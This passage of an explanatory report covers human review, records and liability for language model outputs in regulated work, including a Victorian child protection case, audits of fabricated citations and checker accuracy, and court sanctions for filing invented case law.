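# Human review, records and liability for language model outputs in regulated work

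## What is a consequential output, and who answers for it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text and answers a written request, called a prompt, by producing a likely continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Lawyers, clinicians, bankers, insurers and officials now use them to draft court filings, clinical letters, credit decisions and reports. Most of these people have duties to be accurate, protect confidences and keep records, and those duties still apply when an LLM writes the first draft.

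Two failures recur in regulated work: models produce false content, such as a court case that never took place, and sensitive data leaks through the tool. Organisations' main safeguards are human review before the text takes effect and a record that shows afterwards what happened. In a child protection case in the Australian state of Victoria, both failures occurred and both safeguards fell short.

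### A court report in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child protection worker at Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The court needed the report to decide whether a young child required protection, and what kind. The parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against this child. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's public sector privacy regulator, reconstructed the events in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024.

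The report said the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but it also counted the doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a department lawyer read it, found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report, filed a replacement, told the people affected and notified OVIC. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision about the child, whom the court had already removed from the parents' care under interim orders.

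The leak was harder to establish. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department could not open the account that held the prompts, and its own logs recorded only which staff had visited the website. OVIC therefore had to infer, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had typed in names and other details. The suspect passages were full of names, and removing and restoring them would have taken up the time the worker wanted to save. There was also evidence that the worker had entered client names when showing the tool to colleagues. OVIC treated the entry as an unauthorised disclosure to OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. Privacy lawyers would call it a personal data breach, meaning a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal information.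 Some laws require organisations to report such breaches.

Nobody could say how widely the practice had spread. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100. That figure is uncertain because the reviewers often could not tell ChatGPT's writing from poor casework and sometimes disagreed with one another. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 staff had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

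OVIC found that the department had breached Victoria's Information Privacy Principles 3.1, which requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and 4.1, which requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. The department had general technology policies and privacy training, and it had briefed managers on the risks of generative AI. But at the time it had no specific rules on generative AI tools, no training on them for ordinary staff and no technical block on them. The department accepted both breaches but called the incident isolated. It also contended that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work, but OVIC replied that it had.

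OVIC's compliance notice of 3 September 2024 required the department to forbid child protection staff to use such tools, to block 15 named tools and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and to scan for new ones. Ignoring such a notice is a criminal offence in Victoria. The blocks had to be in place by 5 November 2024 and stay until 5 November 2026, unless the department persuaded OVIC to relax them sooner with evidence of better controls. In August 2026 OVIC's web page on the investigation still had its September 2024 text, with no mention of an extension or amendment. The notice does not require the department to keep the blocks after 5 November 2026 or to reopen access, and the department is still bound by the two privacy principles with or without a notice.

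Formal orders like this one may become rarer. Information Commissioner Sean Morrison told a Victorian parliamentary hearing that his office now makes more use of preliminary inquiries, in which agencies admit a problem and fix it without a compliance notice, according to the transcript, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies* (Integrity and Oversight Committee, 2026).

### Why a false citation can look right

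An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for LLMs, gives the standard formula for the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1:t−1</sub>). The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The formula has no term for truth. LLMs often produce true statements because the training text contains many of them and later training rewards correct answers.

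Legal citations show this weakness. Their form is regular (party names, a year, a law report, a page number) and appears many thousands of times in a model's training text, but the particular combination that identifies one minor judgment may appear once or never. A database with no matching record returns nothing, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, whereas a model can always continue the text. Models do sometimes decline or hedge, but the tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether anything supports it.

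Hallucination is the general name for fluent output that neither its sources nor the facts support. A fabricated citation refers to a case, study, statute, policy or clause that does not exist. A chimeric reference is a fabricated citation built from parts of real publications, such as a real author and a real journal with an invented title, and a quick search will seem to confirm each part. A misrepresented citation names a real source that does not support the claim, so a reader who checks only that the source exists will miss the error. A hallucination can also occur without a citation, as the passage about the doll shows.

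Two formal results suggest that hallucination will not vanish. The first applies to a model calibrated to its training text, meaning roughly that the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies there. Such a model must hallucinate at or above a minimum rate that depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the text. This share indicates how much the text missed. A calibrated model leaves some probability for the missing facts, but it cannot distinguish them from plausible inventions. The second result, from the theory of computation, is that every LLM must hallucinate on some inputs.

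Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that organisations have to govern hallucination rather than wait for it to disappear. The theorems alone only partly support that conclusion. A model that has learned to decline doubtful questions need not stay calibrated, and the second result does not establish how often the bad inputs arise in practice. Measured hallucination rates vary by task and have fallen from one release to the next. OVIC's 2024 statement that these tools do not reason is also dated, since newer models work through hard problems step by step, and OVIC acknowledged that its position might change with the technology. Outputs need checking because errors still occur and a false citation looks the same on the page as a true one.

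In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a chosen collection, such as a case-law database or a hospital's guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model answers from those passages and can cite documents that the reader can open. This makes fabricated citations less likely, but the search may still miss the right document or return an outdated one, and the model can still easily misstate the passages it was given.

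Software can also check an answer against retrieved documents. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a score between 0 and 1 for how far the documents support an answer, with a threshold below which the answer goes to a person. In their example, a clinical answer makes four claims and the guidelines support three, so the score is 0.75. With the threshold at 0.85, the software flags it. Where no documents are available, software can put the same question to the model ten times and group the answers by meaning. Groups of seven, two and one give an entropy, a measure of disagreement, of about 0.80, where full agreement would give 0 and an even three-way split about 1.10. Disagreement is a warning sign, but this check misses a mistake that the model repeats all ten times. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many errors to let through in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the review recommends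 recording that choice with its reasons.

A tool that searches an organisation's own files can also show staff personal information they shouldn't see. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a manager who asks an internal tool for documents on performance procedures and receives colleagues' personal performance plans because someone set the access permissions wrongly.

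### Which outputs are consequential

A consequential output is model output that a person or body relies on in a matter of rights, money, health or liberty. A paragraph sitting unused in a drafts folder becomes consequential if a court relies on it. A regulated setting is work in which law or a professional body sets duties of accuracy, confidentiality or record-keeping. Consequential outputs often arise in regulated settings, but either can occur without the other. A bank's staff newsletter comes from a regulated setting but decides nothing, while two brothers who settle a loan between them on a chatbot's advice rely on a consequential output outside any regulated setting.

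| Field | Consequential output | Duty that makes the setting regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A written argument that cites precedents to a judge | Barristers in England and Wales must not mislead the court |
| Health | A discharge letter that lists a patient's medicines | Doctors in the United Kingdom must keep clear and accurate records |
| Finance | A letter that refuses a loan | Lenders in the United States owe applicants the specific reasons for a refusal |
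| Public administration | A report to a court on a child's safety | Public bodies in Victoria must take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate |

The difficult cases involve outputs used before the decision itself. OVIC tells Victorian bodies to take care even with early steps, such as research or a summary, where the tool "significantly influences or materially assists" the eventual decision. In its example, a woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department, describing serious harm and asking for $20,000. An officer uses an AI tool to cut the complaint to two pages and forwards only the summary. The department calls the matter trivial and offers $1,000, she refuses, and the regulator closes the file. When she later sees the summary, she believes it left out crucial allegations and played down the harm. OVIC considers the regulator's conduct a likely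 breach of the accuracy principle, even though the tool did not make the decision.

A broad reading of "materially assists" could cover almost any help with research. A workable test is how much of the decision-maker's information came through the model. In OVIC's example, the department never saw the original complaint, so it could not have noticed what was missing from the summary.

### Who has to answer

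Chaturvedi and colleagues treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must be identified and must explain its conduct to the forum, which can question it, pass judgment and impose consequences. In the Victorian case, the department was the actor and OVIC was the forum. The department supplied policies, logs and written answers, and OVIC judged its controls inadequate and issued the compliance notice.

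Transparency, explainability and liability are often treated as accountability, but each leaves part of it out. Transparency means making information available. The department could have announced on its website that staff used ChatGPT without having to justify the practice to anyone. Explainability concerns how a system produced an output. A perfect technical account of the sentence about the doll would not settle who should have kept the tool out of child protection work. Liability is legal exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages. A party can be liable without ever having to explain itself. The department was held to account without paying anyone, since the notice ordered changes but awarded no compensation.

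An output passes along a chain of parties. The provider, here OpenAI, develops the AI system or places it on the market. The deployer, here the department, uses it in its own work. A reviewer, here the team manager, carries out human-in-the-loop review, a check by a person who can correct or stop an output before it takes effect. The affected people, here the child, the parents and the carer, are at the end of the chain. Chaturvedi and colleagues add integrators, the firms that build search functions and interfaces on top of a provider's model. A hospital may therefore buy a drafting tool and never deal with the company that trained its model.

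The word "deployer" fits the department awkwardly, since it had neither bought ChatGPT nor told anyone to use it. The department was still responsible, because Victoria's principles put the duty on the organisation that holds the information. Under OVIC's guidance of June 2026, organisations are also responsible for everything generated by the tools they buy, and cannot simply blame the AI. A deployer cannot inspect the model, and the provider may alter it after release, so the system that an organisation tested may differ from the one its staff use a month later. That is a reason for providers to bear part of the responsibility, particularly when they sell a tool for the very task at which it fails. The deployer remains responsible too, because it chose the task or failed to control it, and it holds the file against which someone could have checked the draft.

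Naming a reviewer is not enough either. OVIC warns that people may look less closely at the output of a tool described as intelligent. This is part of a broader tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The manager signed the Victorian report even though it contained contrary evidence, whether from automation bias or haste. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that the literature routinely calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Without those details, the forum can identify who signed but has little else to examine.

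An audit record is a stored account of the prompt, the output, the system that produced the output and what people did with it. With one, OVIC could have read what the worker typed. Affected people have even less evidence than a regulator, since a finished letter may not show that a model wrote any of it. The parents and the carer learned of the disclosure because the department told them, and the woman in OVIC's example learned of the summary only because she asked how anyone could have read her complaint and valued it so low.

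## How often do language models fabricate citations?

Published figures for fabricated citations range from 0.004% to 98%, mostly because they measure different things. Some researchers ask a model for references and count how many do not exist. Others count the nonexistent references in finished documents, after authors and editors have had a chance to remove them. Researchers have the least evidence on how often anyone notices a fabrication. Nearly all the measurements come from science, because public indexes list most research papers and software can check millions of references against them.

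### Asking a model for references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 branches of computer science, then searched for every title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of the 331,809 usable references, 50.3% did not match any real title closely enough to count as real. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 14.2%, followed by GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max at 21% to 24%. Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated between 42% and 59%, and ERNIE 4.5, UI-TARS, Grok 4 Fast and Phi-4 between 72% and 87%. Hunyuan-A13B had the highest rate, at 94.9%. The instructions required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that could list only seven real papers in a narrow field had to invent three more to reach ten.

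Xu and colleagues also turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning for some runs. The average rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence against search because the team reached the models through a third-party service, whose settings may not have turned on the vendors' own search tools.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models without search in four academic fields. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a real record and counted scores below 80 as hallucinations. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other models were GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Small 3 and two Llama 4 models. With a threshold of 65, the rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. The lower threshold is probably more accurate,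 because a model with web search looked up 75 references that scored between 65 and 80 and found that 71 were real.

In both audits, the models fabricated references most often where training text was likely to be scarce. The ten models Naser tested fabricated 26.6% of references in AI and language processing and 50.1% in structural engineering, whose journals are mostly behind paywalls. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the rate rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025.

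Newer models fabricate citations less often than older ones, but the rate is still high. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave each model a passage from a biomedical paper with one reference missing and asked it to supply the reference without searching the web. Across all 26 models, which date from March 2023 to May 2026, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The task may have been unusually hard, since 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and some of those may have no genuine source.

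Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its answers were fabrications. A refusal is much safer for a lawyer or clinician than a fabricated citation, but only Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more than occasionally. At the other end, Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references.

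Even references to real papers often contained errors. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of responses with every field correct, at 54.6%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5.

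Language models fabricate fewer citations when the prompt supplies the documents. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten citations from a list of papers in the prompt. At most 1.2% of any model's citations pointed to something outside the list, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the figure was 0.09%. Tools that find documents themselves fall between models given a list and models given no documents. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that mid-2025 tools had added to those a human found. Of these, 22 were fabricated, none of them by ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web at length before it answers. Another 408 referred to real papers but had at least one detail wrong.

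The usual figure for law comes from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the article found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Those rates cover false or unsupported answers of any kind, not only invented cases, and vendors have since changed the tools.

### What reaches finished papers

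The rate at which a model fabricates citations in a test is a poor estimate of the rate in finished documents, because most references did not come from a model and authors remove some of the fabricated ones. If models supplied 5% of the references in a field, a tenth of those were fabricated, and authors caught half of the fabrications, 0.25% of the published references would be fabricated.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured that rate on the largest scale so far: 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team worked through the references in stages:

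1. Software extracted each reference and picked out its title.
2. It searched for the title in a combined copy of two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
3. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were not academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
4. The software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
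5. The team looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it found a clear match or several papers citing the same title.

The remaining references were "unmatched", but not necessarily fabricated, since papers from before LLMs also contain references that no index can match because of garbled formatting or obscure sources. In all four collections, the unmatched share stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess as fabricated, so they don't have to decide which individual references are fabrications. If 1.0% of references went unmatched before and 1.4% do now, the estimate is 0.4%.

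By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. That came to about 12,700 fabricated citations a month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The team estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trend held to the end of the year.

The figure could be too high or too low. It is too high if anything besides LLMs raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as slower indexing of new work. However, the excess is larger in fields and papers whose wording shows more signs of LLM use, which suggests that LLMs contributed to it. The figure is too low if authors copy fabrications from one another, because the Google Scholar step accepts a title that several papers cite. Zhao and colleagues consider it a lower bound because their method also ignores references with a real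 title and false details.

The team then estimated how many fabricated citations existing screening removes. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions for quality but do not audit reference lists. The papers they rejected had a much higher fabrication rate (2.2% in August 2025), but 78.8% of the fabricated citations were in papers they accepted. For journals, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabrications remained. Some of these may be genuine but obscure works that no editor had reason to remove. The two percentages also come from different collections, so multiplying them would not give a combined survival rate.

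A Lancet audit of medical papers, also led by Topaz, found a much lower rate. According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works, the audit found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is 0.27%, more than 60 times higher. The Lancet figure is lower partly because it averages over three years, including 2023, when fabrications were rare. The team also checked only references with a PubMed identifier and left out the other 23%, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains, and an invented paper is less likely to have an identifier. Practical Neurology reports that the validation estimated how many flagged references were truly fabrications, but not how many fabrications the software missed.

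Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The trend is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the same method produced every figure.

Some invalid citations do not come from language models. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences and found an invalid citation in 1.61% of those from 2025, compared with 0.89% of those from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT's release. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it.

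Nearly nine in ten of the affected conference papers had only one invalid citation, and Zhao and colleagues also found fabrications spread thinly over many papers. A spot check of five random references would miss a single fabrication among 50 nine times out of ten. The same check would almost certainly expose a surgery paper that Topaz and colleagues describe, in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

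### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, İlter rechecked the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the rate at 0.14%.

The original software read citations from PDF files, where spaces often vanish, so it sometimes joined a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that leads to a publication, to the words after it. When the result failed to resolve, the software recorded a hallucination. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled phantoms was a fabrication. Of these, 652 led to the work that had been cited, and 208 matched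 no reference in the paper.

For the second attempt, İlter avoided the PDF problem by reading the reference lists from the papers' source files, and recovered 9,281 references from all 50 papers. Software checked them against four databases, and İlter reviewed the 326 doubtful ones with an AI assistant. İlter found 13 fabrications among the 9,012 checkable references, 11 of them in two papers.

The better software still performed poorly on its own. Its first pass flagged 49 references as likely fabrications, but only five of them were. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) was therefore about 10%, and its recall (the share of real fabrications that it flags) was 38%, or 5 out of 13. Relying on the first pass alone would have given a fabrication rate of 0.54%, nearly four times too high. Recall may be even lower, because the software passed a reference when its title matched a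 real record, without comparing authors, and İlter did not review by hand the 8,645 references that passed.

The correction does not invalidate the larger audit. Zhao and colleagues also read some references from PDFs, but the resulting errors occurred before 2022 too, so subtracting the baseline removes them as long as their rate stays constant. A raw count of unmatched references would include them. İlter's figure of 0.14% comes from 50 papers in one field, without a second reviewer, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%.

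### Why chimeric references pass the checks

Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric references, built from parts of real publications. One cites "ContrastiveMix", a real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on searching for information across languages. The chimeric version keeps the real name and conference but credits Lin, Chen and Liu, changes the subject to understanding speech, and lists the short paper as a long one.

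A title check measures how similar a cited title is to the nearest real one. A chimeric title often scores between 50% and 85%, which software treats as a small discrepancy, like a missing subtitle. Eight of the 13 fabrications fell into that category. Loosening the rule to forgive typing errors lets more fabrications through, while tightening it flags more genuine references with sloppy titles.

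An identifier check tests whether the identifier in a reference leads to a real document. Two of the chimeric references would pass because they carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. One of them cited Self-Refine, a well-known paper by Madaan and colleagues, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title.

Comparing authors works only if the title search has already found the right paper. It exposed two of the nine. For five others, the altered title no longer led to the original, so there was no author list to compare. Because the error in a chimeric reference is in how its details are combined, a checker has to find one record that matches the title, authors, venue, year and identifier together. For a legal citation, the equivalent is to open the judgment and compare the parties, court, date and report number.

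### How accurate are automated checkers?

Many products are now marketed for checking references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on references whose validity was already known, including real papers with swapped authors and titles that were one or two words off. The share of genuine references wrongly flagged ranged from 4% to 70% across checkers.

False alarms matter so much because fabrications are rare. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references in conference papers. The table shows their error rates applied to 1,000 references, 20 fabricated and 980 genuine.

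| Checker | Fabrications caught (of 20) | Genuine references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The combination in the last row did best, but Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based tool alongside the test and regard its score as an upper limit. Access to databases raised the share of fabrications that GPT-5.1 caught from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the share of genuine references wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference if any one database lacked it, and real papers are often missing from one. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging only references that are absent from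 every database and sending the rest to a person.

A checker's ranking can also change with the definition of a hallucination. Citing a real paper with the wrong conference name is an error, but calling it a fabrication is harsh. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) count a citation as a hallucination only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong.

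*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and 2,889 genuine ones. GPTZero, a commercial product, caught 72% of the faulty references, but only 20% of its flags were correct. Gemini 3 Pro caught 75%, with 46% of its flags correct, and the team's own system caught 95%, with 75% correct. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references in this set, but none of the 3,586 in a test set with artificial errors. Shi and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent, which is hard to accept for GPT-5.2. A vendor's score on clean test data may be a poor guide to how its checker performs on a messy document.

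Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to judge whether 100 references were valid. Half were invalid, and the models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The newer models in Kim and colleagues' test did much better, so that result is probably out of date.

False alarms are mainly a problem for people who screen citations in bulk. A lawyer with 30 citations in a brief would get about five false alarms from a checker that wrongly flags 15%, and could clear them in an hour or so. A missed fabrication would do the lawyer far more harm, so a sensitive checker makes sense. But even a sensitive checker misses some fabrications, and a lawyer who opens all 30 sources hardly needs one.

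### How often does anyone notice?

Peer reviewers seldom check for fabricated citations. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing. Of those 30, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference data without checking it. The sample is small, and the true figures may be worse because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated citations, each of which had passed three to five reviewers.

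Fabricated citations are discovered even less often after publication. When Topaz's team completed the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected articles, leaving about 45 with a correction, retraction or other response.

Lists of court decisions on fabricated citations grow by the month, but UNC Law Library points out that they include only cases in which someone noticed the fabrication and a judge wrote about it. A rate cannot be calculated from these lists without knowing how many filings contain fabrications that nobody noticed.

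### What the scholarly figures mean for other work

Zhao and colleagues expect fabricated citations to be more common and harder to find in court filings, government reports and clinical records than in scientific papers, because science has comprehensive indexes, strong habits of citation and several layers of review. They did not measure fabrication in those other documents.

The argument is strongest for clinical and official documents, because a medical note or policy memo makes many claims without citing anything, and there is no index for checking them. Errors in science also reach clinical work. Some of the fabricated references found in the Lancet audit had already spread to systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

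The argument is less convincing for contested litigation. Courts and lawyers have good case-law databases, and an opposing lawyer, unlike a peer reviewer, has a motive to look up every authority. But an unopposed application or a letter to a client has no such reader. Legal databases can also contain fabricated cases. In June 2023 a New York judge attached a fabricated case to a ruling as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis, the main American services, briefly included its full text with working links. Google Scholar likewise has a growing number of entries for papers that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

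These percentages should not be applied to other settings. The 0.27% rate for medical journals, for example, does not predict the rate for tribunal submissions, whose writers, deadlines and tools differ. The pattern of errors is probably similar across settings, though. If models fabricate more where there is little training text, then citations to minor judgments, local regulations and internal policies are riskier than citations to famous cases. All the audits of finished papers described here check only whether a source exists, so they do not measure how often a real source fails to support the claim. Zhao and colleagues believe that misrepresented citations are more common than fabricated ones.

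## What do courts do when fabricated citations are filed?

In early 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The airline had asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it missed the two-year deadline set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. The lawyers' reply cited decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed excerpts from the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

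On 22 June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, he penalised them for defending the fabricated citations as well as for filing them.

The client also lost the chance to argue that the two-year limit had been paused, and the judge dismissed the claim as too late. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that there was a real argument to make, because the federal appeals court for New York had never settled whether anything could pause the limit.

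At least two cases came before Mata. In April 2023 Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing partly written with ChatGPT, and in May a court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself in an appeal had cited fictitious authorities. But Mata became the standard reference, and other courts had cited it 289 times by June 2026, according to Lexis figures reported by UNC Law Library.

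### The duties a fabricated citation breaches

A lawyer who files an invented case usually breaches several duties. The duty of candour forbids misleading the court and requires the lawyer to correct a false statement. The duty of competence requires the lawyer to read the authorities cited. The duty of supervision makes senior lawyers responsible for the work of juniors and assistants. In 2024 the American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises the opinion as requiring lawyers to know the risks, verify all outputs and supervise how their staff use the tools.

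Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court also certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel held in Mata that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule applies to people who represent themselves too, because they sign their own filings.

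England and Wales have no single counterpart to Rule 11. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and solicitors have a similar duty. Courts can also make a wasted costs order, which requires a lawyer to pay costs caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct.

The tool that produced the citation makes no difference. In Flowz Digital v. Dalal, a 2025 California case that Rodriguez describes, a lawyer said he had trusted Lexis+ AI, a product built for legal research. The judge replied that good faith use of a reputable tool "is no excuse" and fined him. Some lawyers may barely notice that they are using AI. In 2026 an English crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. It is understood to have come from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

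Confirming that a case exists is also not enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", in an order quoted by the law firm Steptoe. Reading the case and reasoning about it is the only reliable way to avoid citing it for something it does not say.

### When intent matters

Until 1983, American judges could sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 only for subjective bad faith, and they rarely did. Since then, the test has been whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so a lawyer can be sanctioned for an honest mistake.

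A 1993 amendment created two routes to a sanction. An opponent can ask for one, but must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge can also order the lawyer to explain the filing, with no such grace period. The committee that drafted the amendment wrote that judges would ordinarily do this only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Appeals courts disagree about what that remark means, which matters because, as Rodriguez shows, judges themselves start most proceedings over hallucinated citations.

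| Power | Where | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 sanction at an opponent's request | US federal courts | None, if a reasonable lawyer would not have filed the document |
| Rule 11 sanction on the judge's own initiative | Most US federal circuits | The same |
| Rule 11 sanction on the judge's own initiative | Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Conduct akin to contempt |
| Rule 11 sanction on the judge's own initiative | Second Circuit, which includes New York | Subjective bad faith |
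| Wasted costs order | England and Wales | Negligence is enough |
| Contempt of court | England and Wales | Knowledge that the material was false, or no honest belief that it was true |

In United States v. Cohen (2024), a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, filed a motion citing three nonexistent cases. Cohen had supplied them, and the lawyer assumed that another lawyer on the team had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness at most and imposed no sanction, because the New York standard requires bad faith. In most other circuits, the judge could have sanctioned the lawyer. The New York standard also applied in Mata, where the judge found bad faith in the lawyers' conduct after the airline's challenge.

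The Second Circuit applies the higher standard because a lawyer who cannot withdraw a filing may hold back a bold but legitimate argument for fear of punishment. That concern is fair for disputed readings of real cases, but it has little force when the case does not exist, because nobody needs protection for an argument that a quick database search would have stopped. Rodriguez wants the objective test to apply to every Rule 11 proceeding.

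The English High Court set out its powers in Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, which it decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In Ayinde, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against the council. In the second case, a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court said it could admonish the lawyer publicly, order costs or wasted costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police.

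Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs, an order that required no finding of dishonesty. The High Court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior, but said that decision set no precedent. It also referred her to her regulator.

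### From a rebuke to a suspension

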